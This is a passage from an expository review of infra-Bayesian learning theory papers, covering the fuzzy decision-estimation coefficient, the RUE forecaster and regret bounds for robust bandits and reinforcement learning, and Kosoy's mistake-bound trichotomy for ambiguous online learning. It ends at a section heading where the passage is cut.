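The protocol has the form of a bandit problem in which a single action can be a plan for many steps. In episodic reinforcement learning, the agent goes through episodes of H steps that all start from the same state. Appel and Kosoy treat the choice of a policy for the whole episode as one action, and everything that happens in the episode as one observation. With 10 states, 4 moves in each state and 5 steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies. A regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of arms would be useless here,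 so the theory has to use what different policies have in common.

The agent's target is again the maximin value, which depends only on the hypothesis, so nothing that nature does in particular episodes can raise it. Appel and Kosoy rejected another target, the best action in hindsight, which in this setting is the one policy that would have earned the most over all the episodes. They rejected it because of an exponential lower bound on regret that Tian, Wang, Yu and Sra proved for a family of robust Markov decision processes in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2021).

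### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses, which give a single distribution for each action. Appel and Kosoy start from the constrained DEC, a later version from Foster, Golowich and Han's *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023). It is based on the idea that a good choice of action either earns nearly as much as possible or helps the agent tell hypotheses apart.

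To measure how easily an agent can tell two distributions μ and ν apart, the DEC uses the Hellinger distance D. For a finite number of possible observations o, its square is

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o) · ν(o))

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no observation is possible under both. The sum measures how much they overlap, and the overlaps multiply over several independent observations. For a coin that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time, D² is about 0.005, and the overlap falls to 0.37 after about 200 tosses. If the second coin lands heads 90% of the time, D² is about 0.11, and the overlap falls that far after nine tosses.

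The constrained DEC depends on a forecast M̄, which gives a distribution over observations for each action, and on a tolerance ε. Write f^M(a) for the expected reward of action a under hypothesis M, and p for the distribution from which the agent draws its action. Then

constrained DEC = min over p, max over M, of [highest f^M − average f^M(a)]

where the averages are over p, and M ranges only over hypotheses for which the average of D²(M̄(a), M(a)) is at most ε². Appel and Kosoy call these hypotheses near-mimics of the forecast. Observations gathered with p hardly distinguish them from it, so p should have low regret if any of them is true. The formula ignores all other hypotheses because p produces evidence about them.

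Suppose the forecast is that arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.4. The only alternative is that B pays 1 with probability 0.6. Let ε² be 0.001. If the agent pulls B less than 5% of the time, the alternative is a near-mimic, and the agent loses at least 0.095 per round if the alternative is true. If the agent pulls B slightly more often than that, the alternative is no longer a near-mimic. The only loss left to count is from exploring B when the forecast is right, which is 0.1 in about one round out of twenty. The constrained DEC is therefore about 0.005.

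### Three changes for imprecise hypotheses

When hypotheses assign credal sets to actions, the Hellinger distance between two distributions is no longer enough. Appel and Kosoy define an asymmetric distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ, min over ν in Φ, of D(μ, ν)

The distance from Ψ to Φ is how far the farthest member of Ψ is from Φ. For example, let Ψ allow an arm to give a reward with any probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and let Φ allow 0.4 to 0.9. The distance from Ψ to Φ is 0, because Φ allows everything that Ψ allows. The squared distance from Φ to Ψ is about 0.065, because Φ allows 0.9 and Ψ allows nothing above 0.6. A hypothesis is now a near-mimic if the distance from the forecast to the hypothesis is small. The hypothesis that anything might happen is at distance 0 from every forecast, so no observation can count against it. This does no harm if every action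 could yield no reward under that hypothesis, because its maximin value is then 0 and the agent cannot fall short of it.

Appel and Kosoy's second change is to the regret inside the brackets, where they replace f^M(a) with the reward that the forecast predicts for the agent's action. With credal sets, f^M(a) is a lower expectation, so the original formula would compare the maximin value with the worst case for that action. But regret depends on what the agent earns in the actual environment, which may be much more than in the worst case. Suppose a hypothesis allows arm A to give a reward of 1 with any probability from 0.4 to 0.9 and fixes the probability for arm B at 0.5, while the forecast for A is 0.8. The original formula would assign a regret of 0.1 to pulling A, although the agent expects to earn 0.3 more than the maximin value.

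The last change makes the boundary between near-mimics and other hypotheses gradual. In their 2023 paper, Foster, Golowich and Han analysed an algorithm called E2D+, with a regret bound based on the constrained DEC. Appel and Kosoy could not extend it to credal sets, mainly because they found no way to limit regret against hypotheses too far from the forecast to be near-mimics. Their "fuzzy" DEC gives each hypothesis a weight instead:

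fuzzy DEC = min over p, max over weights w, of Σ w(M) · [highest f^M − average f^M̄(a)]

The weights may add up to at most 1, and the weighted sum of the average squared distances D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) may be at most ε². A hypothesis with an average squared distance of 2ε² can still have a weight of one half, so half its regret counts. If the fuzzy DEC is 0.01, regret against that hypothesis is at most 0.02 in this round. For a hypothesis at 10ε², it is at most 0.1.

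This control over distant hypotheses can make the fuzzy DEC larger than the constrained DEC. In the example with two precise arms, pulling B just over 5% of the time no longer removes the alternative from the calculation. The best choice is now to pull B about 22% of the time, and the fuzzy DEC is 0.044, about nine times the constrained DEC.

Appel and Kosoy also prove that one can compute the fuzzy DEC from another quantity, the offset DEC, which is often easier than working with the weights directly. The offset DEC depends on a number γ, which sets how much regret a unit of information offsets. For each γ, they subtract γ times the average squared distance from the regret and find the p that minimizes the result against the worst hypothesis. The fuzzy DEC is the smallest value, over all γ, of γε² plus the offset DEC (or plus 0, if the offset DEC is negative).

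The forecast can remain an ordinary distribution for each action, because allowing credal sets would not raise the worst-case fuzzy DEC. Replacing a credal set with its member that has the lowest expected reward would leave the predicted reward unchanged and could only move the forecast closer to each hypothesis, so the fuzzy DEC could only rise.

### How the algorithm turns forecasts into actions

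Appel and Kosoy adapt an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions (E2D), which comes from the 2021 paper that introduced the DEC. It relies on a separate forecaster and repeats four steps:

1. The forecaster predicts a distribution over observations for every action.
2. The agent finds the p that minimizes the fuzzy DEC for this forecast, using only the hypotheses it has not yet discarded.
3. It draws an action from p and passes the resulting observation to the forecaster.
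4. For each hypothesis, it adds up the average squared distances from all forecasts so far. It discards the hypothesis if the total exceeds a limit β.

The limit β bounds the forecaster's inaccuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accumulated squared distance from the forecasts to any given true hypothesis must stay within β, whatever the agent and nature do. The tolerance ε in the second step is √(β/T).

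The forecaster also needs an optimism bound, α, which limits how much the forecasts overstate the expected reward of the agent's actions, added up over all rounds. A separate bound is unnecessary for ordinary hypotheses, because accurate forecasts can't overstate rewards by much. Appel and Kosoy give a simple counterexample for imprecise hypotheses. The hypothesis that an arm pays at least 0.7 is true, the arm pays 0.8, and the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. Judged against this hypothesis, the forecasts are perfectly accurate, but they overstate the reward by 0.1 in every round.

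Theorem 1 of the paper states that E2D's regret against any true hypothesis in the class is at most

2T · (fuzzy DEC at ε) + α + 2Tδ

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is the difference between the predicted and the actual expected reward, which adds up to at most α over all rounds. The second is the difference between the maximin value and the predicted reward. In rounds where the true hypothesis lies within the tolerance, this second part is at most the fuzzy DEC, so these rounds contribute at most T times the fuzzy DEC in total. In rounds where the true hypothesis's squared distance from the forecast is k times the permitted amount, the second part is at most k times the fuzzy DEC. The factors k add up to at most β/ε², which equals T, so these rounds also contribute at most T times the fuzzy DEC, and the two contributions together give the 2T in the theorem.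 The theorem's last term covers the chance that one of the forecaster's two bounds fails.

The constrained DEC would not support this argument because it does not limit regret in rounds where the true hypothesis lies beyond the tolerance, and even a good forecaster will have some such rounds.

### A forecaster that imitates a prediction market

It is not obvious how to build a forecaster with small α and β. Appel and Kosoy warn that if the forecaster just averages past outcomes, α may grow in proportion to T. Their solution, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), works like a prediction market. They credit the idea to several earlier works, including Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*.

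RUE assigns a bettor to each hypothesis and gives each bettor some wealth. The forecast acts as the market odds. If the forecast for the chosen action already lies in a bettor's credal set, the bettor has no disagreement with the market and its wealth doesn't change. Otherwise, it bets on the member of its credal set closest to the forecast. Call this member μ and the forecast ν. Observation o then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

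√(μ(o) / ν(o)) + D²(μ, ν)

Bayes' rule would multiply a hypothesis's probability by μ(o)/ν(o), so this is a more cautious version of the same kind of update.

For example, suppose a hypothesis gives an arm a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 of paying, and the forecast is 0.5. The closest value the hypothesis permits is 0.7. A payout multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 1.20, and a miss multiplies it by about 0.80. If the forecast were right, the bettor would break even on average. If the arm pays 70% of the time, the bettor gains about 8% per round on average, and more if the arm pays more often. The bettor therefore gains on average whichever probability in the interval is correct, even if nature keeps changing it within the interval.

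A "pessimistic" bettor keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic. It stakes a small fraction of its wealth, √(ln 2/T) when the number of rounds T is at least three, and profits when the reward is lower than forecast. Another bettor, with very little wealth, always bets on the uniform distribution. It serves only to prevent the forecast from giving any observation a probability of exactly zero, which would cause a division by zero.

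RUE sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the agent observes. It does this by choosing the forecast that minimizes a sum with one term per bettor, weighted by that bettor's wealth. An ordinary bettor's term is twice the squared distance from the forecast to that bettor's credal set, and the pessimist's term is its stake times the predicted reward. At the minimum, shifting the forecast slightly towards any one observation has no first-order effect on the sum. Appel and Kosoy show that the size of this effect equals the bettors' combined gain or loss if that observation occurs, so their total wealth doesn't change.

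Since nobody can own more than the total, no bettor can profit forever. With n hypotheses, RUE starts each of their bettors with a share of 1/(2n), so a bettor's wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2n. If its hypothesis is true, however, the logarithm of its wealth grows at least as fast as the accumulated squared distance from the forecasts, apart from an allowance for bad luck. It follows that

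β = ln(2n/δ)

For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is about 21 regardless of the number of rounds, which is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating with ordinary hypotheses. The pessimist starts with almost half the wealth and can at most roughly double it, so α is at most about 5.4√T for the same δ.

To handle an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy pick finitely many hypotheses, so that every hypothesis in the class is close to one of them, and slightly enlarge the credal sets of those they picked. If some hypothesis in the class is true, the enlarged version of its neighbour is also true, so RUE can treat the enlarged hypotheses as a finite class. This would not work with ordinary hypotheses, because a single distribution that is slightly wrong is false. β depends on the number of hypotheses picked only through its logarithm.

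### What the bounds establish

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on E2D's regret. To show that some problems are hard for every algorithm, Appel and Kosoy start from the forecast that makes the fuzzy DEC largest. They let nature follow a hypothesis while staying as close to that forecast as it can. The agent then gets little information about which hypothesis nature is following, so its regret must be high for at least one of them.

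The upper and lower bounds do not match. The table compares them for different rates at which the fuzzy DEC shrinks as ε approaches 0, and leaves out logarithms and the difficulty of forecasting. The first three rows are Appel and Kosoy's examples, and the last applies the same bounds to a slower rate.

| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | Upper bound on the best possible regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
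| ε | T^0.50 | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^0.75 | T^0.50 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^0.83 | T^0.75 |
| ε^(1/10) | T^0.95 | T^0.94 |

For ordinary hypotheses, the bounds of Foster, Golowich and Han are much closer together. Appel and Kosoy nevertheless write in their abstract that their bounds "fully characterize power-law learnability". They call a problem learnable if, for some p below 1, an algorithm achieves regret of at most a constant times T^p against every hypothesis. If the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, E2D achieves this, given a good enough forecaster. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm achieves it. The bounds are close enough to determine whether any exponent below 1 is possible because, as the table shows, both exponents approach 1 as the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly. In general, they don't identify the best exponent.

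The claim in the abstract needs two qualifications. The positive half requires a forecaster whose α and β both grow more slowly than T, and RUE provides one only if the class is finite or a reasonably small number of hypotheses can approximate it. The definition of learnability is also strict enough to exclude an algorithm with regret of T/ln T, because T/ln T eventually exceeds every power of T below 1. Such an algorithm would still come arbitrarily close to the maximin value per round.

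### The improved bound for linear bandits

Appel and Kosoy first apply the method to the linear hypotheses from Kosoy's journal article. They show that the fuzzy DEC is at most

16 · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(D_W · D_Z) · ε · ln(1/ε)

for small ε. Here D_Z (the dimension of the hypothesis space), D_W (the number of equations per arm) and R play the same roles as in IUCB's bound, and the sine is the quantity written there as S.

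RUE's inaccuracy bound in this setting is about D_Z times a logarithm, so ε is about √(D_Z/T). Multiplying the fuzzy DEC by 2T then gives regret of about

D_Z · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(D_W · T)

up to constants and logarithms. IUCB's bound contains D_Z², whereas here the fuzzy DEC and the forecasting each contribute only √D_Z. For ordinary linear bandits, the new bound is proportional to the number of features, which matches the known optimum apart from logarithms. It thus closes the gap that Kosoy had listed as an open problem.

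Appel and Kosoy quote the earlier bound with the square root of D_W, but the journal article has D_W to the power 5/6, so they may have improved on the article in that factor too. However, they assume finitely many actions and observations, although the bound doesn't depend on how many there are.

In Kosoy's example of a doctor who adjusts one patient's drugs every month, the coefficient of √T was about 4,600. If R has the same value under both papers' definitions, the new coefficient is 10 × 2 × 12 × √5, or about 540. Ignoring constants and logarithms again, the guarantee becomes informative after about 290,000 months (24,000 years) instead of 21 million months.

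### The improved bound for reinforcement learning

The second application is to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions per state and H steps per episode. T now counts episodes. For each step, state and action, a hypothesis gives a credal set over the next reward and the next state. As with bandits, the problem is equivalent to a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary. Tian and colleagues studied such games to understand learning among several agents.

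Appel and Kosoy require each hypothesis to be "1-bounded", meaning that nature has some permitted way of behaving under which the expected reward over the rest of the episode never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. Tian and colleagues do not assume this.

To bound the fuzzy DEC, Appel and Kosoy measure the distance between a forecast and a hypothesis separately at each step of the episode and add up the results. They then look for one policy that both earns reward and explores well. It works with a bonus for each state at each step, which is larger if the policy seldom reaches that state. For information price γ, the bonus for a state that the policy reaches with probability P is at most 2A/(γP). The policy collects this bonus with probability P, so on average each state and step adds at most 2A/γ, however rare the state is. Summing over S states and H steps, with a small extra term for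 the start of the episode, gives a bound of 2(HSA + 1)/γ on the offset DEC. The best choice of γ then gives a fuzzy DEC of at most

2 · √(2(HSA + 1)) · ε

The forecaster presents a different problem because a credal set can have any convex shape. Describing one can take infinitely many numbers, so RUE cannot cover the whole class with finitely many hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy avoid this by replacing each hypothesis with a much simpler one. For every state and step, the simpler hypothesis specifies one recommended action and a lower bound on that action's expected reward plus a value assigned to the next state. It leaves the consequences of all other actions open. If the original hypothesis is true, so is its replacement, and low regret against the replacement implies low regret against the original.

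Each claim involves one number per possible next state and one constant. There are HS claims, so a replacement hypothesis has about HS² numbers in total. For these hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy construct a special forecaster based on the ideas behind RUE, with an inaccuracy bound of about HS² times a logarithm. This makes ε about √(HS²/T), and E2D's regret is then about

T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H · √(S³AT)

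again up to constants and logarithms. The forecaster's optimism bound is only about H√T, so it doesn't change the result.

The best earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). The new one is smaller when

H · S^(3/2) · A^(1/2) · T^(1/2) < H² · S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Dividing both sides by H² · S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · T^(1/2) leaves S^(7/6) · A^(1/6) / H < T^(1/6), and raising this to the sixth power gives

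T > S⁷A / H⁶

With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the new bound is smaller than the other bound after 2,560 episodes. At that point both formulas give 16,000, but an agent could lose at most 2,560 if each episode is worth at most 1. The new bound falls below the number of episodes only after H²S³A = 100,000 episodes.

Even this comparison favours the new bound, because the earlier bound has an extra factor of H. Appel and Kosoy explain that this is because Tian and colleagues did not assume 1-boundedness. Without that factor, the condition becomes T > S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes in the same example. Most of the difference comes from the number of states, which enters the new bound as S^(3/2) and the old one as S^(1/3).

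The new bound is better because it grows more slowly. When the number of episodes increases by a factor of 100, the new bound grows by a factor of 10 and the old one by about 22. Appel and Kosoy thus show that regret against the maximin value need only grow like √T in robust reinforcement learning, as in bandit problems.

### What the algorithms would cost to run

Appel and Kosoy state that they do not address computational efficiency. RUE needs an account for every hypothesis. In the patient example, their formula for covering the class to within a Hellinger distance of 0.01 gives about 10⁷⁰ hypotheses, and no computer could store that many accounts. The regret bound remains moderate because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 160.

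In the reinforcement learning problem, even finding the policy is difficult, because the exploration bonuses depend on how often the policy reaches each state, and the policy depends on the bonuses. Appel and Kosoy use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that some policy is consistent with its own bonuses, but the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. Xie, Chen, Wang and Yang published a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games in 2020. Its regret grows like √T, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy consider this requirement unnatural for their purposes. In their setting, the opponent's move is nature's choice of a distribution, and the agent sees only an outcome drawn from it.

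## The COLT 2026 paper on predictions with several labels

The bandit article and the COLT 2025 paper both judge an agent by the reward it earns. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) instead studies a learner that only predicts labels and receives no reward. A hypothesis can still leave the next label open, but it does so by listing the possible labels without assigning them probabilities. Kosoy's main result is that the number of mistakes even the best learner may have to make over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly like √N, or equals N, depending on the hypotheses. The 38-page paper, like the two before it, contains no experiments.

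### Online classification and the Littlestone dimension

In online classification, a learner receives instances one at a time, predicts a label for each, and then sees the correct label. The instances might be emails, for example, with the labels "spam" and "not spam". A hypothesis is a rule that gives each instance one label. The basic theory assumes realizability, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses gives the correct label for every instance. The instances may come in any order, and theorists imagine an adversary who picks the worst order for the learner. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the learner's wrong predictions against any such adversary.

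With two labels and finitely many hypotheses, the learner can predict the label that most of the remaining hypotheses predict. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner with 1,000 hypotheses makes at most nine mistakes, however long the game lasts.

The exact optimum is the Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, who published the underlying theory in 1988. The adversary's plan can be drawn as a tree in which each branching point has an instance and two branches with different labels. The adversary shows the instance and then follows a branch that the learner did not predict, so the learner makes a mistake at every step. The plan works if every route through the tree has a hypothesis that agrees with all its labels. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which all routes are equally long. If there is no deepest tree, the adversary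 can force a mistake in every round. In ordinary online classification, the optimal number of mistakes is therefore either bounded by a constant or equal to N.

### Predicting a set of labels

Kosoy gives the example of predicting how a car will move. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, but the driver decides where it goes within those limits. A hypothesis about the car can therefore list the possible next positions without choosing among them. She prefers such lists to probabilities when the process keeps changing, because the meaning of the probabilities is then unclear. Even well-defined probabilities may be much harder to learn than the list.

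A hypothesis h in this setting assigns a set of permitted labels to each instance, and there are finitely many labels in total. The adversary first chooses a true hypothesis h\* from the learner's class and keeps it secret. Each round then has three steps:

1. The adversary shows an instance x.
2. The learner predicts a set of labels, α.
3. The adversary reveals one label y from the permitted set h\*(x).

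The prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x)

The predicted set must contain the revealed label and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy calls leaving out the revealed label an overconfidence mistake and including a forbidden label an underconfidence mistake.

The learner sees only y. It can recognize an overconfidence mistake because the revealed label is missing from its prediction, but it cannot recognize an underconfidence mistake without knowing h\*(x).

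Without the rule against forbidden labels, the learner could predict every label every time. Moran and colleagues, in *List Online Classification* (2023), prevent this by limiting how many labels a prediction may contain. *Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback* (2023) covers the reverse case, in which the learner predicts one label and then sees a whole set of acceptable ones. Kosoy's learner never sees the whole set, and the adversary might never reveal some of the permitted labels, so she cannot require the learner to predict h\*(x) exactly.

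The simplest interesting case has two labels, 0 and 1, and one instance that comes up in every round. A narrow hypothesis allows only 0, and a wide hypothesis allows both labels. A learner that always predicts {0, 1} makes no mistakes if the wide hypothesis is true. If the narrow one is true, the learner is wrong in every round but cannot detect its mistakes, because it sees only 0s, which the wide hypothesis also allows.

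It is safer to start with {0}. This prediction is always correct under the narrow hypothesis, and under the wide one it is correct until the adversary reveals a 1. The learner then makes a mistake, but the 1 rules out the narrow hypothesis, so the learner can predict {0, 1} from then on. The learner therefore makes at most one mistake, which is the best possible result.

### Why some problems cost about √N mistakes

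With many instances, starting with the smaller set can fail badly. Kosoy's example is a class with one hypothesis for each whole number k. Hypothesis k allows only label 1 on instance k and both labels on every other instance.

If the learner predicts {1} on every new instance, the adversary can show a new instance in each round and reveal a 0. Each of these mistakes refutes only one of infinitely many hypotheses. If the learner always predicts {0, 1}, the adversary can show instance k in every round and reveal a 1, and the learner is again wrong every time.

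A compromise works much better. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The learner predicts {0, 1} the first 100 times an instance comes up and {1} after that, but if it ever sees a 0 on an instance, it predicts {0, 1} for that instance from then on. The prediction {0, 1} is wrong only on instance k, so it causes at most 100 mistakes. The prediction {1} can be wrong once on each other instance, but only after that instance has come up 100 times, so it causes at most 99 mistakes. The learner therefore makes at most 199 mistakes, and over N rounds the same method gives a bound of about 2√N.

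No learner can do much better, because the adversary can force 99 mistakes within the same 10,000 rounds. It starts with instance 0. When the learner predicts {1}, the adversary reveals a 0 and moves on to the next instance, which costs the learner one certain mistake. When the learner predicts {0, 1}, the adversary reveals a 1 and stays on the same instance. Predictions of {0, 1} count as mistakes only if the current instance is k. Once the certain mistakes and the {0, 1} predictions on the current instance add up to 99, the adversary stops and makes the current instance k. (Any other prediction leaves out the label 1, which is always permitted, so the adversary can reveal it and force a mistake. If the learner doesn't randomize, the adversary can work out the whole game in advance and choose k at the start, as the rules require.)

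### The trichotomy

Kosoy states the general result in terms of two numbers. L is the Littlestone dimension of the class when each set of labels counts as a single label. It is the optimal number of mistakes for a learner that has to predict the permitted set exactly but sees the whole set after each round. AL, the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, measures the difficulty of the actual game, in which the learner sees only one label. L is never larger than AL, which leaves three possibilities:

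| L | AL | Optimal number of mistakes in N rounds | Example class |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | at most a constant | the narrow and the wide hypothesis |
| finite | infinite | √N, up to logarithmic factors | one hypothesis for each special instance k |
| infinite | infinite | N | every possible assignment of {0}, {1}, {0, 1} or no label to infinitely many instances |

In the √N example, L is 1. A learner that saw the permitted sets would predict {0, 1} on every new instance and would be wrong only on instance k. The large number of mistakes in Kosoy's game therefore comes entirely from the poorer feedback.

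In the last example, the adversary shows a new instance in every round, and nothing the learner has seen helps it. If the learner predicts {0, 1}, the permitted set turns out to be {1}. If it predicts a smaller set, the adversary reveals a label that the learner left out.

Finite classes always belong in the first row, but the constant can be large. Kosoy proves that AL is at most the number of hypotheses minus one, and that a finite special-instance class reaches this limit. With 1,000 hypotheses in such a class, the adversary can force 999 mistakes in a game of a million rounds, compared with at most nine for 1,000 hypotheses in ordinary two-label classification.

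### How trees give the exact number

AL also comes from trees that represent the adversary's plans, but they are more complicated than Littlestone's. A branching point can have any number of branches, each with a different label, and one of them is the default. If the learner's prediction leaves out one of these labels, the adversary reveals that label and causes an overconfidence mistake. If the prediction contains all of them, the adversary takes the default branch, so this counts as an underconfidence mistake if the hypothesis at the end of the route forbids any label at that branching point. As before, the hypothesis must allow every label along the route.

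A route may include steps where the learner makes no mistake, so Kosoy counts only the steps where it does. The rank of a tree is the smallest number of mistakes on any route through it, and AL is the highest rank that any tree for the class can have. For the narrow and the wide hypothesis, a tree with one branching point is enough to reach that rank. The default branch has label 0 and leads to the narrow hypothesis, and the other has label 1 and leads to the wide one. Predicting {0, 1} is a mistake because the learner ends at the narrow hypothesis, which forbids 1, and predicting {0} is a mistake because the learner then sees a 1. Each route has one mistake, so AL is 1.

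Kosoy proves that the optimal number of mistakes over N rounds equals the highest rank of any tree with depth at most N. No learner can guarantee fewer mistakes, because each tree is a strategy for the adversary. To show that a learner can achieve this number, she extends Littlestone's optimal algorithm. Her version records, for each surviving hypothesis, how many mistakes the learner has made if that hypothesis is true. Littlestone's algorithm needs no such record because its learner observes its mistakes. For each possible prediction, Kosoy's algorithm then calculates the highest total of past and future mistakes that the adversary could still reach, and chooses the prediction with the lowest total.

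The total cannot rise from one round to the next. Suppose the adversary could reach a total of at least r whatever the learner predicted. Each prediction would then have its own tree showing how the adversary could do this. Kosoy joins some of these trees at a new root to get one tree for the previous round, which shows that the adversary could already have reached r. At the end of the game, the total is the number of mistakes the learner made, so the learner cannot make more mistakes than the rank at the start.

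Kosoy also uses trees to show that no class has a mistake bound that grows like log N or the cube root of N. Any tree of rank m² contains a smaller tree that forces m mistakes within m² rounds. To find the smaller tree, she follows the default branches down from the root until m of them count as mistakes against a single hypothesis, and cuts out the steps in between. A learner that stays on this path makes m mistakes. A learner that leaves it makes one mistake and enters a subtree whose rank is still at least (m − 1)², which she trims in the same way. If AL is infinite, trees of every rank exist, so the adversary can always force at least √N mistakes, rounded down.

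Randomizing helps the learner only by a constant factor. In the special-instance class, it can reduce the expected number of mistakes by at most half.

### An algorithm for the middle case

Kosoy uses a second algorithm, a weighted vote among hypotheses, to show that about √N mistakes are also enough when L is finite. The algorithm starts with finitely many hypotheses of equal weight. Whenever the learner's prediction would have been an underconfidence mistake under some hypothesis, the algorithm multiplies that hypothesis's weight by μ, a number slightly above 1. It removes hypotheses that the revealed label refutes. The prediction includes a label only if the hypotheses that allow it have nearly all of the remaining weight. With two labels and μ = 1.01, the threshold in the special-instance class is about 99% of that weight.

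Familiar voting algorithms reduce the weight of hypotheses that have predicted badly. Kosoy's algorithm instead gives more weight to hypotheses under which the learner itself has done badly, so that it takes more care to avoid further mistakes under them. Suppose the special-instance class has 1,000 hypotheses and the adversary keeps showing instance 7 with the label 1. At first, only a thousandth of the weight is against the label 0, and the algorithm predicts {0, 1}. The weight of hypothesis 7 grows by 1% each round. After about 230 rounds it exceeds 1% of the total, and the algorithm switches to {1}. The algorithm thus reaches the compromise described above without instructions specific to this class.

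The proof follows the total weight. If the revealed label was not in the prediction, the hypotheses that allowed it held less than the threshold, and all others drop out. If it was in the prediction, only hypotheses that forbid one of the predicted labels gain weight, and for each label these hold very little. Either way, the total grows by a factor of only about 1 + (μ − 1)² per round, up to a constant in front of the square. The weight of the true hypothesis cannot exceed the total, which limits how many mistakes the learner can have made under it. With the best choice of μ, the limit is proportional to

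√(N · ln(number of hypotheses))

For the special-instance class with a million hypotheses and a million rounds, the constants in Kosoy's proof give a limit of about 16,000 mistakes.

An infinite class needs one more step. If the learner could see the permitted sets, Littlestone's algorithm would predict them with at most L errors. The learner can't see them, so Kosoy imagines running the algorithm on its own predictions, with corrections in up to L of the N rounds. Each choice of rounds and corrections defines an artificial hypothesis, and one of these agrees with the true hypothesis on every instance that comes up. There are finitely many, so the weighted vote applies. Their number grows roughly like N to the power L, and its logarithm adds only a factor of about √(L · log N) to the bound.

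The proof shows what is possible, but running the algorithm would take a lot of computation. With two labels, L = 3 and 10,000 rounds, there are more than four trillion artificial hypotheses.

### Apple tasting

Researchers had already found a similar trichotomy in a problem called apple tasting, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long described in a 2000 paper of the same name. A learner must accept good apples and reject bad ones. It tastes every apple it accepts and so learns whether it was right, but learns nothing about the apples it rejects.

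Kosoy translates apple tasting into her own setting. The translated hypothesis allows only the label 1 for an apple that the original hypothesis classes as good, and both 0 and 1 for an apple it classes as bad. Predicting {1} corresponds to accepting the apple, and predicting {0, 1} to rejecting it. Accepting a bad apple is then an overconfidence mistake, which the learner detects, while rejecting a good one is an underconfidence mistake, which goes undetected. The special-instance class corresponds to an orchard with endless varieties of apple, only one of which is good.

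Kosoy proves that the optimal number of mistakes is the same in both versions for learners that do not randomize. Apple tasting is thus essentially a special case of ambiguous online learning with two labels. The pattern of three growth rates was therefore not new in itself. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2025), in *A Trichotomy for List Transductive Online Learning*, also prove a trichotomy for another setting where learners output several labels. Kosoy's contribution is a theory that covers any finite number of labels and gives the exact optimum through AL.

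The connection also lets her use a lower bound by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, which implies that, for finite classes, her bounds are within a factor of about l√(log N) of the optimum, where l is the number of labels. She shows with a separate construction that the factor l in her upper bound could shrink to √l at best, but she leaves both gaps open.

### How far the paper is infra-Bayesian

An ambiguous hypothesis is a simple kind of imprecise hypothesis. Allowing the labels 0 and 1 without preferring either amounts to allowing every probability distribution over them. Kosoy's old example of a bit sequence whose even bits are all 0 fits the new setting exactly. The instance is the sequence so far, and the hypothesis allows {0} in even positions and {0, 1} in odd ones. But the setting cannot express the hypothesis that a slot machine pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. Both outcomes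 are possible, so the hypothesis would have to allow both, which loses the bounds on the probability.

Like the regret bounds of Appel and Kosoy, the mistake bounds hold for every true hypothesis in the class. If a narrow and a wide hypothesis both fit the revealed labels, the learner has to meet the standard set by the narrow one.

The paper still assumes realizability, which a single forbidden label violates. Kosoy gives the example of a messaging app that learns which emojis suit a conversation. Its users may occasionally pick one that makes no sense. She ignores such noise to keep the mathematics simple, and reports that her first attempts to drop the assumption suggest that the classical methods do not carry over.

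The paper does not use infra-Bayesian decision theory. It has no lower expectations or maximin values, and the learner updates by discarding refuted hypotheses, without the offsets that infradistributions need. Kosoy discusses her bandit article and the COLT 2025 paper as related work with much more general hypotheses and a very different measure of success. One of her open problems is a version in which each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over labels, which would be closer to the setting of those two papers.

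In her forum comments, Kosoy presents the paper as her first rigorous work on compositional learning theory, which concerns learners that build a model by adding one part at a time. Such a learner has only a partial model until it finishes, so the theory needs to define partial models. Infra-Bayesianism offers one definition, but its maximin rule makes the treatment of whatever the model leaves unspecified depend heavily on the reward function. Kosoy left rewards out because she expects incremental learning to depend much less on the reward function. A programmer, for instance, can learn which symbols may follow which in a new language before deciding what to write in it.

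The paper has not yet led to a compositional learning algorithm. Kosoy mentions unpublished results showing that AL behaves well under some ways of splitting a hypothesis class into parts, but says her attempts to find efficient algorithms have not produced much. She also thinks work on robust reinforcement learning suggests an easier version, in which the learner predicts just one label. The forecaster in the COLT 2025 paper likewise outputs a single distribution for each action. When she announced the paper, Kosoy was more optimistic about other approaches to compositional learning.

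The paper therefore contributes to infra-Bayesianism a result about learning from hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. It provides no evidence for the other half of the theory, which is choosing actions by their worst case, because all its theorems would still hold if that rule were a mistake.

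## What was kept, renamed and left out between the posts and the papers

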